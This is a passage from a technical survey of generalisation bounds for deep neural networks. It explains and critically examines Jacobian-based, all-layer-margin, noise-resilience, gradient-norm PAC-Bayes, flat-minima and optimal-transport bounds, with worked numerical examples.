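$$A=\Big(1+\sum_{i=1}^m\|W_i^\top\|_{2,1}^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2},\qquad B=\Big(1+\sum_{i=1}^m\|W_i\|_{1,1}^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

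Here $\|W_i\|_{1,1}$ is the sum of the absolute values of the matrix's entries, and $\tilde O$ again hides constants and logarithms.

The bound no longer contains the product of the spectral norms, but it still depends on the weight norms, which appear in $A$ and $B$ as sums over the layers. It also depends on the individual spectral norms through $\sigma$. Wei and Ma count weight matrices and activations as separate layers, and the Jacobian across a single weight matrix is that matrix, so $\sigma$ is at least as large as the spectral norm of every weight matrix.

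How much this helps depends on the depth. Suppose every weight matrix has spectral norm 2, the margin is 1, the hidden activations have norms no larger than those of the inputs, and every interlayer Jacobian on the training data has norm at most 2. The table compares the factors that multiply the weight norms in the main terms of the two bounds, leaving out the $B$ term. The factor in Bartlett and colleagues' bound is $2^{m-1}$ instead of $2^m$ because the bound divides each layer's weight norm by that layer's spectral norm.

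| Weight matrices | Bartlett and colleagues, $2^{m-1}$ | Wei and Ma, $\sigma/\gamma+m^3\sigma^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 512 | 4,002 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 32,002 |
| 40 | about $5.5\times10^{11}$ | 256,002 |

Wei and Ma's factor becomes the smaller of the two at 15 layers, but it is still far too large for a useful guarantee. At 20 layers the factor is 32,002, and $\sqrt n$ would cancel it only with about a billion examples. The growth is polynomial only if $\sigma$ and $t$ do not grow exponentially with depth, which has to be measured for each network.

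The five-layer example with the matrix $\operatorname{diag}(10,1)$ shows why the theorem needs all the interlayer Jacobians. Its input Jacobian is small and doesn't show how sensitive the output is to the weights, because the first unit of the second layer is exactly at the ReLU's kink. If we round the kink very slightly, so that the slope at zero is one half, the input Jacobian still has norm 1. But the Jacobian of the output with respect to the first hidden layer has a norm of about 5,000, so $\sigma$ reflects this sensitivity.

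### How the proof works

The proof treats the network as a composition of $2m-1$ layers that alternately multiply by a weight matrix and apply the activation. Like the proof by Bartlett and colleagues, it replaces each layer with one from a finite list, called a cover, and must bound how much later layers amplify the resulting errors. Measuring this amplification only at the training examples is not enough, because the replacements slightly change the hidden layers' values, and the amplification at these new values has not been measured.

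Wei and Ma therefore multiply the loss by switches. Let $z_i(x)$ be the output of layer $i$, let $J_{j\leftarrow i}(x)$ be the Jacobian across layers $i$ to $j$, and let the original loss $\ell$ lie between 0 and 1. The modified loss is

$$\tilde\ell(x)=1-\big(1-\ell(x)\big)\prod_i S\!\left(\frac{\|z_i(x)\|}{s_i}\right)\prod_{i\le j}S\!\left(\frac{\|J_{j\leftarrow i}(x)\|_{\mathrm{op}}}{\kappa_{j\leftarrow i}}\right),$$

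where $s_i$ and $\kappa_{j\leftarrow i}$ are thresholds. The switch $S(u)$ equals 1 for $u\le1$, falls in a straight line to 0 at $u=2$, and stays there. If an input has a loss of 0.2 and one of its Jacobians is 1.5 times its threshold, that switch is at 0.5 and the modified loss is $1-0.8\times0.5=0.6$.

The modified loss is never smaller than the original, so any upper bound on the modified loss also holds for the original. If each threshold is the largest value on the training data, every switch equals 1 at every training example, so the training loss stays the same.

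The remaining step is to show that the modified loss is Lipschitz in every hidden layer, with a constant that does not grow exponentially. Wei and Ma first tried switches only for the derivatives of the loss with respect to each layer. Those switches flatten the loss where it is steep, but they also depend on the hidden layers and may change abruptly. By the chain rule, each derivative is a product of the Jacobians of all later layers, and switches on the whole product do not limit how fast the product changes.

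Switches for every pair of layers solve this. Suppose that a small disturbance enters after layer $i$. To change the Jacobian across layers $a$ to $b$, it has to change the slopes in some layer $c$ between them. Up to a constant, the resulting change in the switch, per unit of disturbance, is at most

$$\frac{\kappa_{b\leftarrow c+1}\;\cdot\;\beta\,\kappa_{c-1\leftarrow i+1}\;\cdot\;\kappa_{c-1\leftarrow a}}{\kappa_{b\leftarrow a}}.$$

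The disturbance grows by a factor of at most $\kappa_{c-1\leftarrow i+1}$ by the time it reaches layer $c$. The smoothness constant $\beta$ limits how much the activation's slopes at that layer change in response. The Jacobians across the layers on either side of $c$ multiply this change. The division by $\kappa_{b\leftarrow a}$ comes from the slope of the switch.

This step turns exponential dependence on depth into polynomial dependence. Each $\kappa$ is a threshold for a whole block of layers, so the proof never multiplies the norms of individual layers together. If all thresholds equal $\sigma$, the expression is $\beta\sigma^2$, and there are on the order of $m^3$ ways to choose $a$, $b$ and $c$, which gives the $m^3\sigma^2$ in the theorem. The term $\sigma/\gamma$ comes from the original loss, whose slope with respect to the network's output is at most $1/\gamma$.

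The next step is to cover the modified loss, which is no longer a simple chain of layers because each layer's Jacobian also affects the switches. Wei and Ma draw the calculation as a graph with an extra node for each layer's Jacobian, and prove that the logarithms of the list lengths add up over the nodes. Each weight matrix is approximated twice. The list length depends on $\|W_i^\top\|_{2,1}$ when the matrix is approximated as a layer, and on $\|W_i\|_{1,1}$ when it is approximated as a Jacobian. The activation function adds nothing to the total because it is the same for every network in the class. Dudley's entropy integral, a standard result, then converts the list lengths into a bound on the Rademacher complexity.

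The argument so far requires choosing the thresholds before seeing the data, but the training maxima are known only afterwards. Wei and Ma therefore apply the result to a grid of thresholds that double from one point to the next, and they divide the failure probability $\delta$ among the grid points. Some grid point is then within about a factor of 2 of the maxima, whatever they turn out to be. Dividing $\delta$ loosens the bound by an amount that grows with the square root of the number of thresholds. There are on the order of $m^2$ thresholds, which explains the $m$ in the theorem's last term.

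The zigzag network is consistent with the theorem because the bound is large for this network. A network needs very large weights or an activation with a very large smoothness constant to turn from a plateau to a steep slope within a tiny distance. The proof requires these worst-case quantities.

### Maxima and smooth activations

The theorem uses the largest Jacobian on the training set, not the average. If one image in 50,000 has a Jacobian 100 times larger than all the others, the term $m^3\sigma^2$ grows by a factor of 10,000. The bound also combines the largest Jacobian, the largest hidden layer and the smallest margin as if they came from the same image, though they may come from three different ones.

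The proof would also work with thresholds below the maxima, provided that the examples above them count as full or partial training errors. Arora and colleagues similarly remark that ignoring a fraction $\zeta$ of outliers in their compression bound adds $\zeta$ to the error. Both changes would stop a few unusual images from dominating the bound, though neither replaces the maximum with a mean.

The step with $\beta$ requires a smooth activation. A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1, so an arbitrarily small disturbance can change a Jacobian greatly. Wei and Ma also sketch a version for ReLU networks, with further switches that require every pre-activation (the number that enters a ReLU) to stay away from zero. This prevents the slopes from jumping, but the bound then contains one divided by the smallest absolute value of any unit's pre-activation on any training example.

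To compare their bound with the norm-based ones, Wei and Ma trained image classifiers called WideResNets, with depths of 10, 16, 22 and 28, on CIFAR-10. For each one they computed

$$\frac1\gamma\sum_i\Big(\max_x\|z_i(x)\|\Big)\Big(\max_x\|J_{\mathrm{out}\leftarrow i+1}(x)\|_{\mathrm{op}}\Big),$$

where $J_{\mathrm{out}\leftarrow i+1}$ is the Jacobian of the network's output with respect to layer $i$. This quantity was much smaller than the product of spectral norms divided by the margin, and it grew far less with depth.

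The comparison covers only the leading terms. It leaves out the remaining weight norms and the terms from the Jacobian switches, including the $m^3\sigma^2$ that dominates the table above. It also uses only one trained network per depth. The theorem does not strictly apply to these networks because they have ReLUs and skip connections, although Wei and Ma say that a slight change to the proof would allow for the skip connections.

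### The all-layer margin

The switches and graphs are needed because the ordinary margin looks only at the output, where errors from all layers have already grown. Wei and Ma (2019), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, replace it with a margin that involves every layer. They add a disturbance $v_i$ to each layer, scaled by the size of the layer's input:

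$$z_i=f_i(z_{i-1})+v_i\,\|z_{i-1}\|.$$

The all-layer margin $\rho_w(x,y)$ is the smallest value of $\sqrt{\sum_i\|v_i\|^2}$ for which the network misclassifies $x$. It is zero if the network already gets $x$ wrong.

For example, suppose the network is $f_w(x)=w_1w_2x$ with $w_1=2$, $w_2=3$ and $x=1$, and the sign of the output decides the class. The output is 6. A disturbance of size 2 in the first layer moves the hidden unit from 2 to 0, which brings the output to the boundary between the classes. Reaching the boundary by disturbing only the second layer takes a disturbance of size 3, and splitting the disturbance between the layers does not help. The all-layer margin is therefore 2.

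For networks with no training errors, the resulting bound is, up to constants and a small term of order $(\ln n+\ln(1/\delta))/n$,

$$L_D(w)\lesssim\frac{\ln^2 n}{\sqrt n}\Big(\sum_i C_i\Big)\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n\frac{1}{\rho_w(x_k,y_k)^2}},$$

where $C_i$ measures the complexity of layer $i$ alone and is typically a weight norm.

The proof is short because replacing layers barely changes the all-layer margin. Suppose we replace each $f_i$ with $\hat f_i$. Take the smallest disturbance that fools the original network, and add to it, in each layer, the difference between the outputs of $f_i$ and $\hat f_i$. The hidden layers of the new network then equal those of the old one, so it makes the same mistake. The two margins therefore differ by at most

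$$\sqrt{\sum_i\|f_i-\hat f_i\|_{\mathrm{op}}^2},$$

where $\|g\|_{\mathrm{op}}$ is the largest ratio of $\|g(z)\|$ to $\|z\|$. The disturbance cancels each layer's error where it arises, before later layers can amplify it. No Lipschitz constant of the rest of the network appears, so there is no need for switches, and the complexities of the layers simply add up.

The amplification has moved into the margin itself: if later layers strongly amplify changes at an example, a small disturbance is enough to fool the network there. Jacobians measure this approximately:

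$$\rho_w(x,y)\gtrsim\frac{\gamma(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_i\|z_{i-1}(x)\|^2\,\|J_{\mathrm{out}\leftarrow i+1}(x)\|_{\mathrm{op}}^2}},$$

where $\gamma(x)$ is the ordinary margin at $x$. The exact version has extra terms with interlayer Jacobians and the smoothness constant of the activation, because the Jacobian at $x$ describes only very small disturbances.

All the quantities in this formula belong to the same example, and the bound takes a root mean square over examples instead of a maximum. If $1/\rho_w$ is 100 for one image and 1 for the other 49,999, the maximum is 100 but the root mean square is about 1.1. However, the main term contains a somewhat larger weight norm than in the first paper. For ReLU networks, the bound holds in terms of the all-layer margin and does not depend on the pre-activations, but this margin is hard to compute exactly. The version with Jacobians still needs a smooth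 activation.

### Noise that is harmless on new data

In *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) reach a similar result for ReLU networks by adding noise to the weights. To apply a PAC-Bayes bound to the original network, they must show that the noise rarely changes the network's predictions, on new data as well as on the training sample. They only require that most draws of the noise are harmless for each input, whereas Neyshabur and colleagues chose noise so small that a typical draw was harmless for all inputs at once.

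The proof starts from the conditions that, at every training example, the hidden-layer outputs and interlayer Jacobians are not too large and the pre-activations are not too close to zero. It then extends these conditions to new data one at a time, starting from the lowest layers. If the conditions for the lower layers hold at an input, noise in the weights barely changes the quantities in the next layer. The next condition therefore holds for the noisy network on the training data, and a PAC-Bayes bound extends it to most new inputs. Because the noise changes so little, the condition also holds for the original network on those inputs. The same argument then applies one layer higher.

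The result is

$$L_D(w)\le\widehat L_\gamma(w)+\tilde O\!\left(m\sqrt{\frac{\|w-w_0\|^2}{\sigma_*^2\,n}}\right),$$

where $w_0$ is the random starting point of training and $\sigma_*$ is the largest noise level at which every step works. The factor $m$ appears because the number of conditions grows with the depth. Large Jacobians, large hidden layers, small margins and small pre-activations all reduce $\sigma_*$.

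The bound is large mainly because it grows as the smallest pre-activation approaches zero. In the five-layer example, that pre-activation is exactly zero, so the bound is infinite. In practice, a few units always have pre-activations close to zero for some training image. Nagarajan and Kolter measured the terms of their bound on MNIST, using networks with 40 units per layer. The terms without pre-activations were mostly between 1 and 100, while the corresponding term with the product of spectral norms reached $10^3$ to $10^5$. But the pre-activation term made the whole bound orders of magnitude larger than earlier bounds, except in the deepest networks tested, which had 28 layers.

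Ignoring the 5% of training images with the smallest pre-activations reduced that term to about $10^4$. Ignoring the half of each image's units closest to zero reduced it to about 100. Neither version is a valid bound, but the reductions show that a small minority of extreme values accounts for much of the term's size.

In the experiment, the terms based on measured Jacobians and hidden layers still grew exponentially with depth $m$, roughly as $1.57^m$, compared with $2.15^m$ for the earlier bounds. At these rates, ten more layers multiply the measured terms by about 90 and the earlier bounds by about 2,100. A bound that is polynomial in the measured Jacobians can therefore still grow exponentially with depth if the Jacobians do.

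### The Jacobian with respect to the weights

All these bounds use interlayer Jacobians. *Generalization Guarantees for Neural Networks via Harnessing the Low-rank Structure* (Oymak, Fabian and colleagues, 2019) instead uses the parameter Jacobian, stacked over all training examples into one matrix $J$. Let $e$ be the vector of all residuals. As long as $J$ stays nearly constant, a step of gradient descent on the squared loss with step size $\eta$ changes $e$ to about $(I-\eta JJ^\top)e$. Each step therefore multiplies the part of $e$ along a left singular vector of $J$ with singular value $\lambda$ by about $1-\eta\lambda^2$. With $\eta=0.5$, ten steps reduce the part with $\lambda=1$ to about a thousandth of its size, but leave about 95% of the part with $\lambda=0.1$.

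Oymak and colleagues call the directions with large singular values the information space and the rest the nuisance space. In their experiments on deep networks, $J$ had a few large singular values and many small ones. Most of the label vector lay in the information space, while label noise fell in the nuisance space. Their bound is small when the labels lie mostly in the information space, because the network then learns them quickly and training can stop before the network fits much of the noise.

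The theorems apply to gradient descent on the squared loss for networks with one hidden layer, a smooth activation and a fixed output layer. They compare the Jacobian during training with a fixed reference, which can be its typical value at a random initialisation or its actual value at any other starting point, such as a pre-trained network. The analysis therefore describes training that stays close enough to its starting point for the Jacobian to change little, whereas the bounds with interlayer Jacobians apply to the final network regardless of how it was trained.

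## Is it enough that gradients are small on average?

An average over the data would be less sensitive to a few unusual images than the maximum in Wei and Ma's first theorem. Gat, Adi and colleagues (2022) addressed Bartlett and colleagues' question in *On the Importance of Gradient Norm in PAC-Bayesian Bounds* with a bound that contains such an average. The bound uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x\ell$. By the chain rule, this is the transposed input Jacobian times the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs.

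### From sampling error to gradients

Gat and colleagues start from a PAC-Bayes bound that also covers unbounded losses such as cross-entropy. One has to choose a number $\lambda>0$, as well as the prior $P$, before seeing the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every posterior $Q$ at once,

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}L_D(w)\le\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}L_S(w)+\frac{\Psi(\lambda)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda},$$

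$$\Psi(\lambda)=\ln\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_S\,e^{\lambda(L_D(w)-L_S(w))}.$$

The moment term $\Psi(\lambda)$ measures how far a network's sample loss tends to fall below its expected loss when the network is drawn from the prior, with exponentially more weight on large differences. A larger $\lambda$ shrinks the other two terms but raises $\Psi(\lambda)$.

If the loss lies between 0 and $B$, Hoeffding's lemma gives $\Psi(\lambda)\le\lambda^2B^2/8n$. This bound uses only the range of the loss, so it is the same for a network with almost the same loss on every input as for one whose loss jumps between 0 and $B$. Calculating $\Psi(\lambda)$ directly is impractical because it involves multiplying an exponentially large number by an exponentially small one. Adi, Nemcovsky and colleagues (2020) could compute it on MNIST only up to $\lambda=25$ in *On the generalization of bayesian deep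 nets for multi-class classification*, an earlier version of this work. Standard bounds need a $\lambda$ of about 240, roughly the square root of the number of training images.

The derivation first fixes a network $w$. Because the examples are independent, the average over samples is $e^{\lambda L_D(w)}M(\lambda/n)^n$, where $M(\alpha)=\mathbb{E}_D\,e^{-\alpha\ell}$. Herbst's argument, a standard method in probability theory, differentiates $\frac1\alpha\ln M(\alpha)$ with respect to $\alpha$. The derivative contains an entropy,

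$$\mathrm{Ent}[F]=\mathbb{E}[F\ln F]-\mathbb{E}[F]\ln\mathbb{E}[F],$$

which is zero if $F$ is constant and positive if $F$ varies. Integrating the derivative gives the identity

$$\ln\mathbb{E}_S\,e^{\lambda(L_D(w)-L_S(w))}=\lambda\int_0^{\lambda/n}\frac{\mathrm{Ent}[e^{-\alpha\ell}]}{\alpha^2M(\alpha)}\,d\alpha.$$

The Gaussian log-Sobolev inequality then replaces the entropy with a gradient. If $x$ is Gaussian with independent coordinates of variance $\sigma_x^2$, every smooth function $f$ satisfies

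$$\mathrm{Ent}[e^{f(x)}]\le\frac{\sigma_x^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla f(x)\|^2e^{f(x)}\big].$$

Setting $f=-\alpha\ell$ produces a factor of $\alpha^2$, which cancels the one in the integral. Finally, for a non-negative loss and $\lambda\le n$, $e^{-\alpha\ell}$ is at most 1 and $M(\alpha)$ is at least $e^{-L_D(w)}$. The result is

$$\Psi(\lambda)\le\ln\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda^2\sigma_x^2}{2n}\,e^{L_D(w)}\,\mathbb{E}_D\|\nabla_x\ell\|^2\right).$$

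This is Theorem 3.6 in the paper. Theorem 3.5 is simpler and assumes two constants, $b$ and $g$, such that every network has an expected loss of at most $b$ and an average squared gradient of at most $g$. The bound then becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}L_D(w)\le\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}L_S(w)+\frac{\lambda e^b g\sigma_x^2}{2n}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}.$$

For example, suppose $b=0.5$, $g\sigma_x^2=0.1$ and the largest possible loss is 10. Hoeffding's lemma bounds $\Psi(\lambda)$ by $12.5\,\lambda^2/n$, whereas the gradient version bounds it by about $0.08\,\lambda^2/n$, which is 150 times smaller.

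With the best $\lambda$, the last two terms add up to $\sqrt{2e^bg\sigma_x^2(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta))/n}$. When the average gradient is small, the bound therefore grows less as the posterior moves away from the prior. Choosing $\lambda=n$ divides the KL divergence by $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$, but it leaves a gradient term of $e^bg\sigma_x^2/2$ that does not shrink as the sample grows, so this choice makes sense only if the gradients are tiny.

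### The gradients belong to random networks

Gat and colleagues compared their bound with earlier ones, using $\lambda=n$ and a prior variance of 0.01. For a three-layer fully connected network on MNIST, they report a value of 0.04, compared with 0.41 for a bound by Dziugaite and Roy, and 1.86 and 3.36 for two bounds that assume a limit on the loss. For a network with three convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, they report 0.05, compared with 4.81 and 8.37 for the last two.

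These numbers look too good. A misclassified image has a cross-entropy loss of at least $\ln2\approx0.69$, because the network assigns the correct class a probability of at most one half. An expected loss of 0.05 would imply an error rate of at most about 7%, but small convolutional networks usually get well over 10% of new CIFAR-10 images wrong.

One possible explanation is that the bound averages over the prior. The gradients in $\Psi(\lambda)$ are those of networks drawn from the prior, before training. The trained network enters only through its training loss and its KL divergence, so making its input Jacobian smaller doesn't improve the moment term. Gat and colleagues found that the average squared gradient of these random networks was tiny and shrank with depth. They attribute this to vanishing gradients and acknowledge that a network whose gradients vanish cannot fit its training data.

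Measuring average gradients in typical random networks is also not enough, because the bound averages an exponential over the prior, and rare networks can dominate that average. Suppose $\lambda=n=60{,}000$ and $\sigma_x^2=0.1$. A network with an expected loss of 2.3, the loss from guessing uniformly among ten classes, and an average squared gradient of 1 has an exponent of about 30,000. Even if the prior gives such networks a total probability of one in a million, they raise the limit on $\Psi(\lambda)$ to nearly 30,000 and the bound by about 0.5, yet a few hundred random draws would almost certainly miss them.

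For a Gaussian prior and cross-entropy loss, the limit in Theorem 3.6 is infinite. If we multiply the last layer's weights by $s$, the loss on misclassified inputs grows in proportion to $s$ and the squared gradient in proportion to $s^2$. The exponent grows like $s^2e^{cs}$ for some $c>0$, while the density of the Gaussian prior falls only like $e^{-s^2/2\sigma_P^2}$, where $\sigma_P^2$ is the prior variance. The finite values that Gat and colleagues report presumably come from a limited number of draws. For linear classifiers with a Lipschitz loss, they avoid the factor $e^{L_D(w)}$ and prove a finite bound. But this bound allows $\lambda$ to grow only like $\sqrt n$, and the limit on $\Psi(\lambda)$ is about 0.14 per weight.

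### Gaussian inputs and balanced labels

The log-Sobolev step assumes that the inputs with a given label follow a Gaussian distribution. The dataset is then a mixture of Gaussians, and its entropy is the average entropy within each label plus the entropy between labels. Gradients bound only the first term. Gat and colleagues remove the second by assuming that the average of $e^{-\alpha\ell}$ is the same for every label.

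A classifier that answers "cat" for every image shows why the proof needs the balance condition. Its input gradient is zero everywhere, so the gradient term is zero. But its error rate on a sample still depends on how many cats the sample contains, so the sampling error is not zero. The theorem by Adi and colleagues did not include the balance condition, and this classifier is a counterexample to that theorem.

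Gat and colleagues point out that a mixture with enough Gaussians can approximate any smooth distribution. However, using several Gaussians per label makes the balance condition stricter, because the average of $e^{-\alpha\ell}$ must be the same for every Gaussian. With a very narrow Gaussian around each possible image, the gradient term almost disappears, but the condition requires nearly the same loss on every image.

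They checked the balance condition with ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The standard deviation of the loss across labels was at most 0.022, and the mean loss was 4.605. This mean equals $\ln100$, the loss from giving 100 classes equal probability, so the networks seem to have been untrained. Untrained networks are the right ones to check for a prior centred on random weights, but the exponential average also includes rarer networks that strongly favour some classes.

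### Taking the gradient in the weights

Haddouche, Viallard and colleagues (2024), in *A PAC-Bayesian Link Between Generalisation and Flat Minima*, criticise the average over the prior because nothing makes those gradients small. They instead apply a similar inequality to the posterior, so that the gradients are those of the trained network with noise in its weights. A distribution $Q$ satisfies a Poincaré inequality with constant $c_Q$ if, for every smooth function $f$,

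$$\mathrm{Var}_{w\sim Q}f(w)\le c_Q\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\|\nabla f(w)\|^2.$$

Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction has $c_Q=\sigma^2$.

The theorem also needs a limit on how unevenly the loss is spread over examples. Write $\bar\ell(x,y)$ for the average loss of the noisy network at one example. There must be a constant $C$ such that $\mathbb{E}_D[\bar\ell^2]\le C\,\mathbb{E}_D[\bar\ell]$, which is always true if the loss lies between 0 and $C$. For any fixed $\lambda$ between 0 and $2/C$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all sample sizes and all such posteriors at once,

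$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}L_D(w)\le\frac{1}{1-\lambda C/2}\left(\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}L_S(w)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda n}\right)+\frac{\lambda c_Q}{2-\lambda C}\,\Gamma,$$

where $\Gamma=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\mathbb{E}_D\|\nabla_w\ell\|^2$ is the average squared gradient in the weights.

The proof starts from a known bound with the extra term $\frac\lambda2\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\mathbb{E}_D[\ell^2]$. At each example, the average squared loss is the variance of the loss under the noise plus the square of its mean. The Poincaré inequality bounds the variance, and the condition on $C$ bounds the squared mean by $C$ times the expected loss. Moving that last term to the left-hand side gives the theorem.

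With $\lambda=1/C$, the right-hand side becomes

$$2\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}L_S(w)+\frac{2C\big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)\big)}{n}+\frac{c_Q}{C}\,\Gamma.$$

If the noisy network has almost no training loss and its gradients on new data almost vanish, the bound falls like $1/n$ until it reaches the level set by the loss and gradient terms. Haddouche and colleagues call this a transitory fast rate. If the gradients stay constant, a smaller $\lambda$ gives the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate.

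The noise level affects both the KL divergence and the gradient term. With a Gaussian prior of the same variance $\sigma^2$ around $w_0$, the two terms are $C\|w-w_0\|^2/(\sigma^2n)$ and $\sigma^2\Gamma/C$. If $\Gamma$ did not depend on $\sigma$, the best noise level would make their sum

$$2\,\|w-w_0\|\sqrt{\Gamma/n}.$$

For $n=60{,}000$, a distance of 10 and $\Gamma=1$, this is only 0.08. With $C=0.5$, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 0.14 per weight. In a network with 7,800 weights, the noise vector would have a length of about 13, more than the distance covered in training. One has to measure whether the gradients and the training loss stay small that far from the trained weights.

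Haddouche and colleagues trained a convolutional network of about that size on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and estimated $C$ on test images. $C$ fell from roughly 0.55 to 0.45 during training. They conclude that flat minima improve generalisation in neural networks, but they did not compute the gradient term or the bound. Their noise had a standard deviation of only $10^{-4}$. With a prior of the same variance and $C=0.5$, the KL term would be below 1 only if training moved the weights by less than about 0.035.

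For a loss between 0 and 1, the proof does not need gradients, because $\ell^2\le\ell$. Setting $\lambda=1$ then gives the bound $2\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}L_S(w)+2(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta))/n$. The gradient version with $C=0.5$ halves the factor in front of the KL divergence but adds $2c_Q\Gamma$. Its advantage is clearer for unbounded losses, where the simpler proof does not apply.

### What the gradient term has to do with flatness

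Haddouche and colleagues link their gradient term to the Hessian trace by stating that, under certain conditions, the trace is twice the average squared loss gradient. For squared loss at a perfect fit, the trace is instead twice the average squared norm of the parameter Jacobian. In the two-weight example, the loss gradient is zero but the trace is 26. For cross-entropy, the average squared loss gradient equals the trace of the Hessian's Gauss–Newton part if the labels follow the network's predicted probabilities.

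Noise makes the gradient term depend on curvature in a different way. If the gradient at an example is zero at the trained weights, a small weight change $u$ changes the gradient to about $Hu$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the loss at that example. Averaged over the noise, the squared norm of the gradient is then $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squared eigenvalues of $H$, which is $676\sigma^2$ in the two-weight network. The gradient term therefore measures flatness, but it depends on the squares of the eigenvalues.

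Since $\Gamma$ is an average over new data, we can't compute it from the training sample. Haddouche and colleagues also prove a version that uses training gradients, but it requires the squared gradients to satisfy a condition like the one on $C$, as well as a smoothness constant $G$ that holds for all weights and examples. The factor that multiplies the KL divergence includes $G^2$. With $\sigma=0.14$, $C=0.5$ and $G=1{,}000$, the part containing $G^2$ alone makes this factor about 6,000 times larger, so worst-case curvature can dominate a bound based on measured gradients.

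Another version of the theorem adds the input gradient of the trained network, averaged over the noise, and replaces the condition on $C$ with a limit on the expected loss. This version also requires the data distribution itself to satisfy a Poincaré inequality. The inequality fails for data with separate classes if we differentiate only with respect to the image, because the label varies even though its gradient is zero. The classifier that always answers "cat" causes the same problem.

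One result avoids both population gradients and smoothness constants. It applies to the Gibbs posterior, which multiplies the prior density by $e^{-\gamma L_S(w)}$ and so favours weights with a low training loss. If the prior is Gaussian with variance $\sigma_P^2$, a log-Sobolev inequality gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\frac{\gamma^2\sigma_P^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\|\nabla L_S(w)\|^2.$$

For losses between 0 and 1, all terms of the resulting bound are averages over the training sample and the Gibbs posterior. However, one has to draw weights from this posterior, which ordinary training does not do.

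The inequality can also be very loose. Suppose the training loss is quadratic, with its minimum at the centre of the prior and curvature $a$ in each of $p$ directions. When $\gamma a\sigma_P^2=1{,}000$, the true divergence is about $3p$, but the gradient bound is about $500p$. In this example, $\gamma$ times the average squared gradient is almost exactly $ap$, the Hessian trace, while the true divergence grows only with the logarithm of the curvature.

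### The complexity of the gradients themselves

Haddouche and colleagues also prove a bound for a single trained network. It contains the diameter of the set of allowed weights times $\|\nabla L_D(w)-\nabla L_S(w)\|$, the size of the difference between the population and training gradients. It also contains a smoothness constant times $\|w-w_0\|^2$. Bounding the gradient difference raises the familiar problem that $w$ depends on the training sample.

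Banerjee, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Loss Gradient Gaussian Width based Generalization and Optimization Guarantees*, control it for a whole class of weights at once. For each $w$, they stack the loss gradients of all $n$ examples into one long vector and divide it by $\sqrt n$. If $\xi(w)$ is the result and $z$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, the Loss Gradient Gaussian Width is

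$$\mathcal W=\mathbb{E}_z\sup_w\langle\xi(w),z\rangle.$$

It measures how well the gradients in the class can line up with random noise, much as Rademacher complexity does for losses.

A bound on gradients gives a bound on the loss only if a small gradient implies a nearly optimal loss. Banerjee and colleagues assume a constant $c$ such that $L_D(w)-\min L_D\le c\,\|\nabla L_D(w)\|$ for every $w$ in the class. If individual gradients are also bounded, then up to constants, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

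$$L_D(w)-\min L_D\lesssim c\left(\|\nabla L_S(w)\|+\frac{\mathcal W}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

This bound compares the network with the best one in its class instead of with its own training loss. It holds for any training algorithm, and training can make the first term on the right small.

The assumption about small gradients fails at stationary points with high loss. In the two-weight example with label 6, both gradients are zero at $w=(0,0)$, but the loss there is 36. Banerjee and colleagues measured the ratio of loss to gradient norm while training three networks and found values below 5. This supports the assumption for the weights reached during training, but the theorem requires it to hold throughout the class. A common variant that uses the squared gradient norm required a constant above 100 for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

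The width itself can stay constant as $n$ grows or increase like $\sqrt n$, depending on how the gradients of different examples align. In the second case, $\mathcal W/\sqrt n$ does not shrink with more data. An earlier version of the paper linked the width to the eigenvalues of the loss Hessian. We can see the connection by taking the class to be a ball of radius $\rho$ so small that the gradients change almost linearly. The width is then at most about

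$$\rho\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|H_i\|_F^2},$$

where $H_i$ is the Hessian at example $i$ and $\|H_i\|_F^2$ is the sum of its squared eigenvalues. A million eigenvalues of 0.01 have a sum of 10,000, but the square root of their summed squares is only 10. A single eigenvalue of 10,000 gives 10,000 for both.

The ball has to be fixed before seeing the data, and it may need to be so large that this approximation no longer holds. Banerjee and colleagues' 2025 version instead bounds the width for a single example by the Gaussian width of the last hidden layer's outputs. This bound does not establish how the width grows when the gradients of many examples are stacked.

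Differences between gradients also matter if we replace the KL divergence with a distance between weights. Beck, Ochs and Fadili (2026), in *Optimal Transport PAC-Bayes Bounds*, use the cost of moving the prior's probability to where the posterior puts it. If the cost is the distance moved, the cheapest plan has an average cost equal to the Wasserstein-1 distance $W_1(Q,P)$. Let $\Delta(w)=L_D(w)-L_S(w)$ be the generalisation gap, and suppose that, for almost every sample, $|\Delta(w)^2-\Delta(w')^2|\le\kappa_n\|w-w'\|$ for all $w$ and $w'$. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior satisfies

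$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}L_D(w)\le\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}L_S(w)+\sqrt{\kappa_n\,W_1(Q,P)+\frac{\ln(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}.$$

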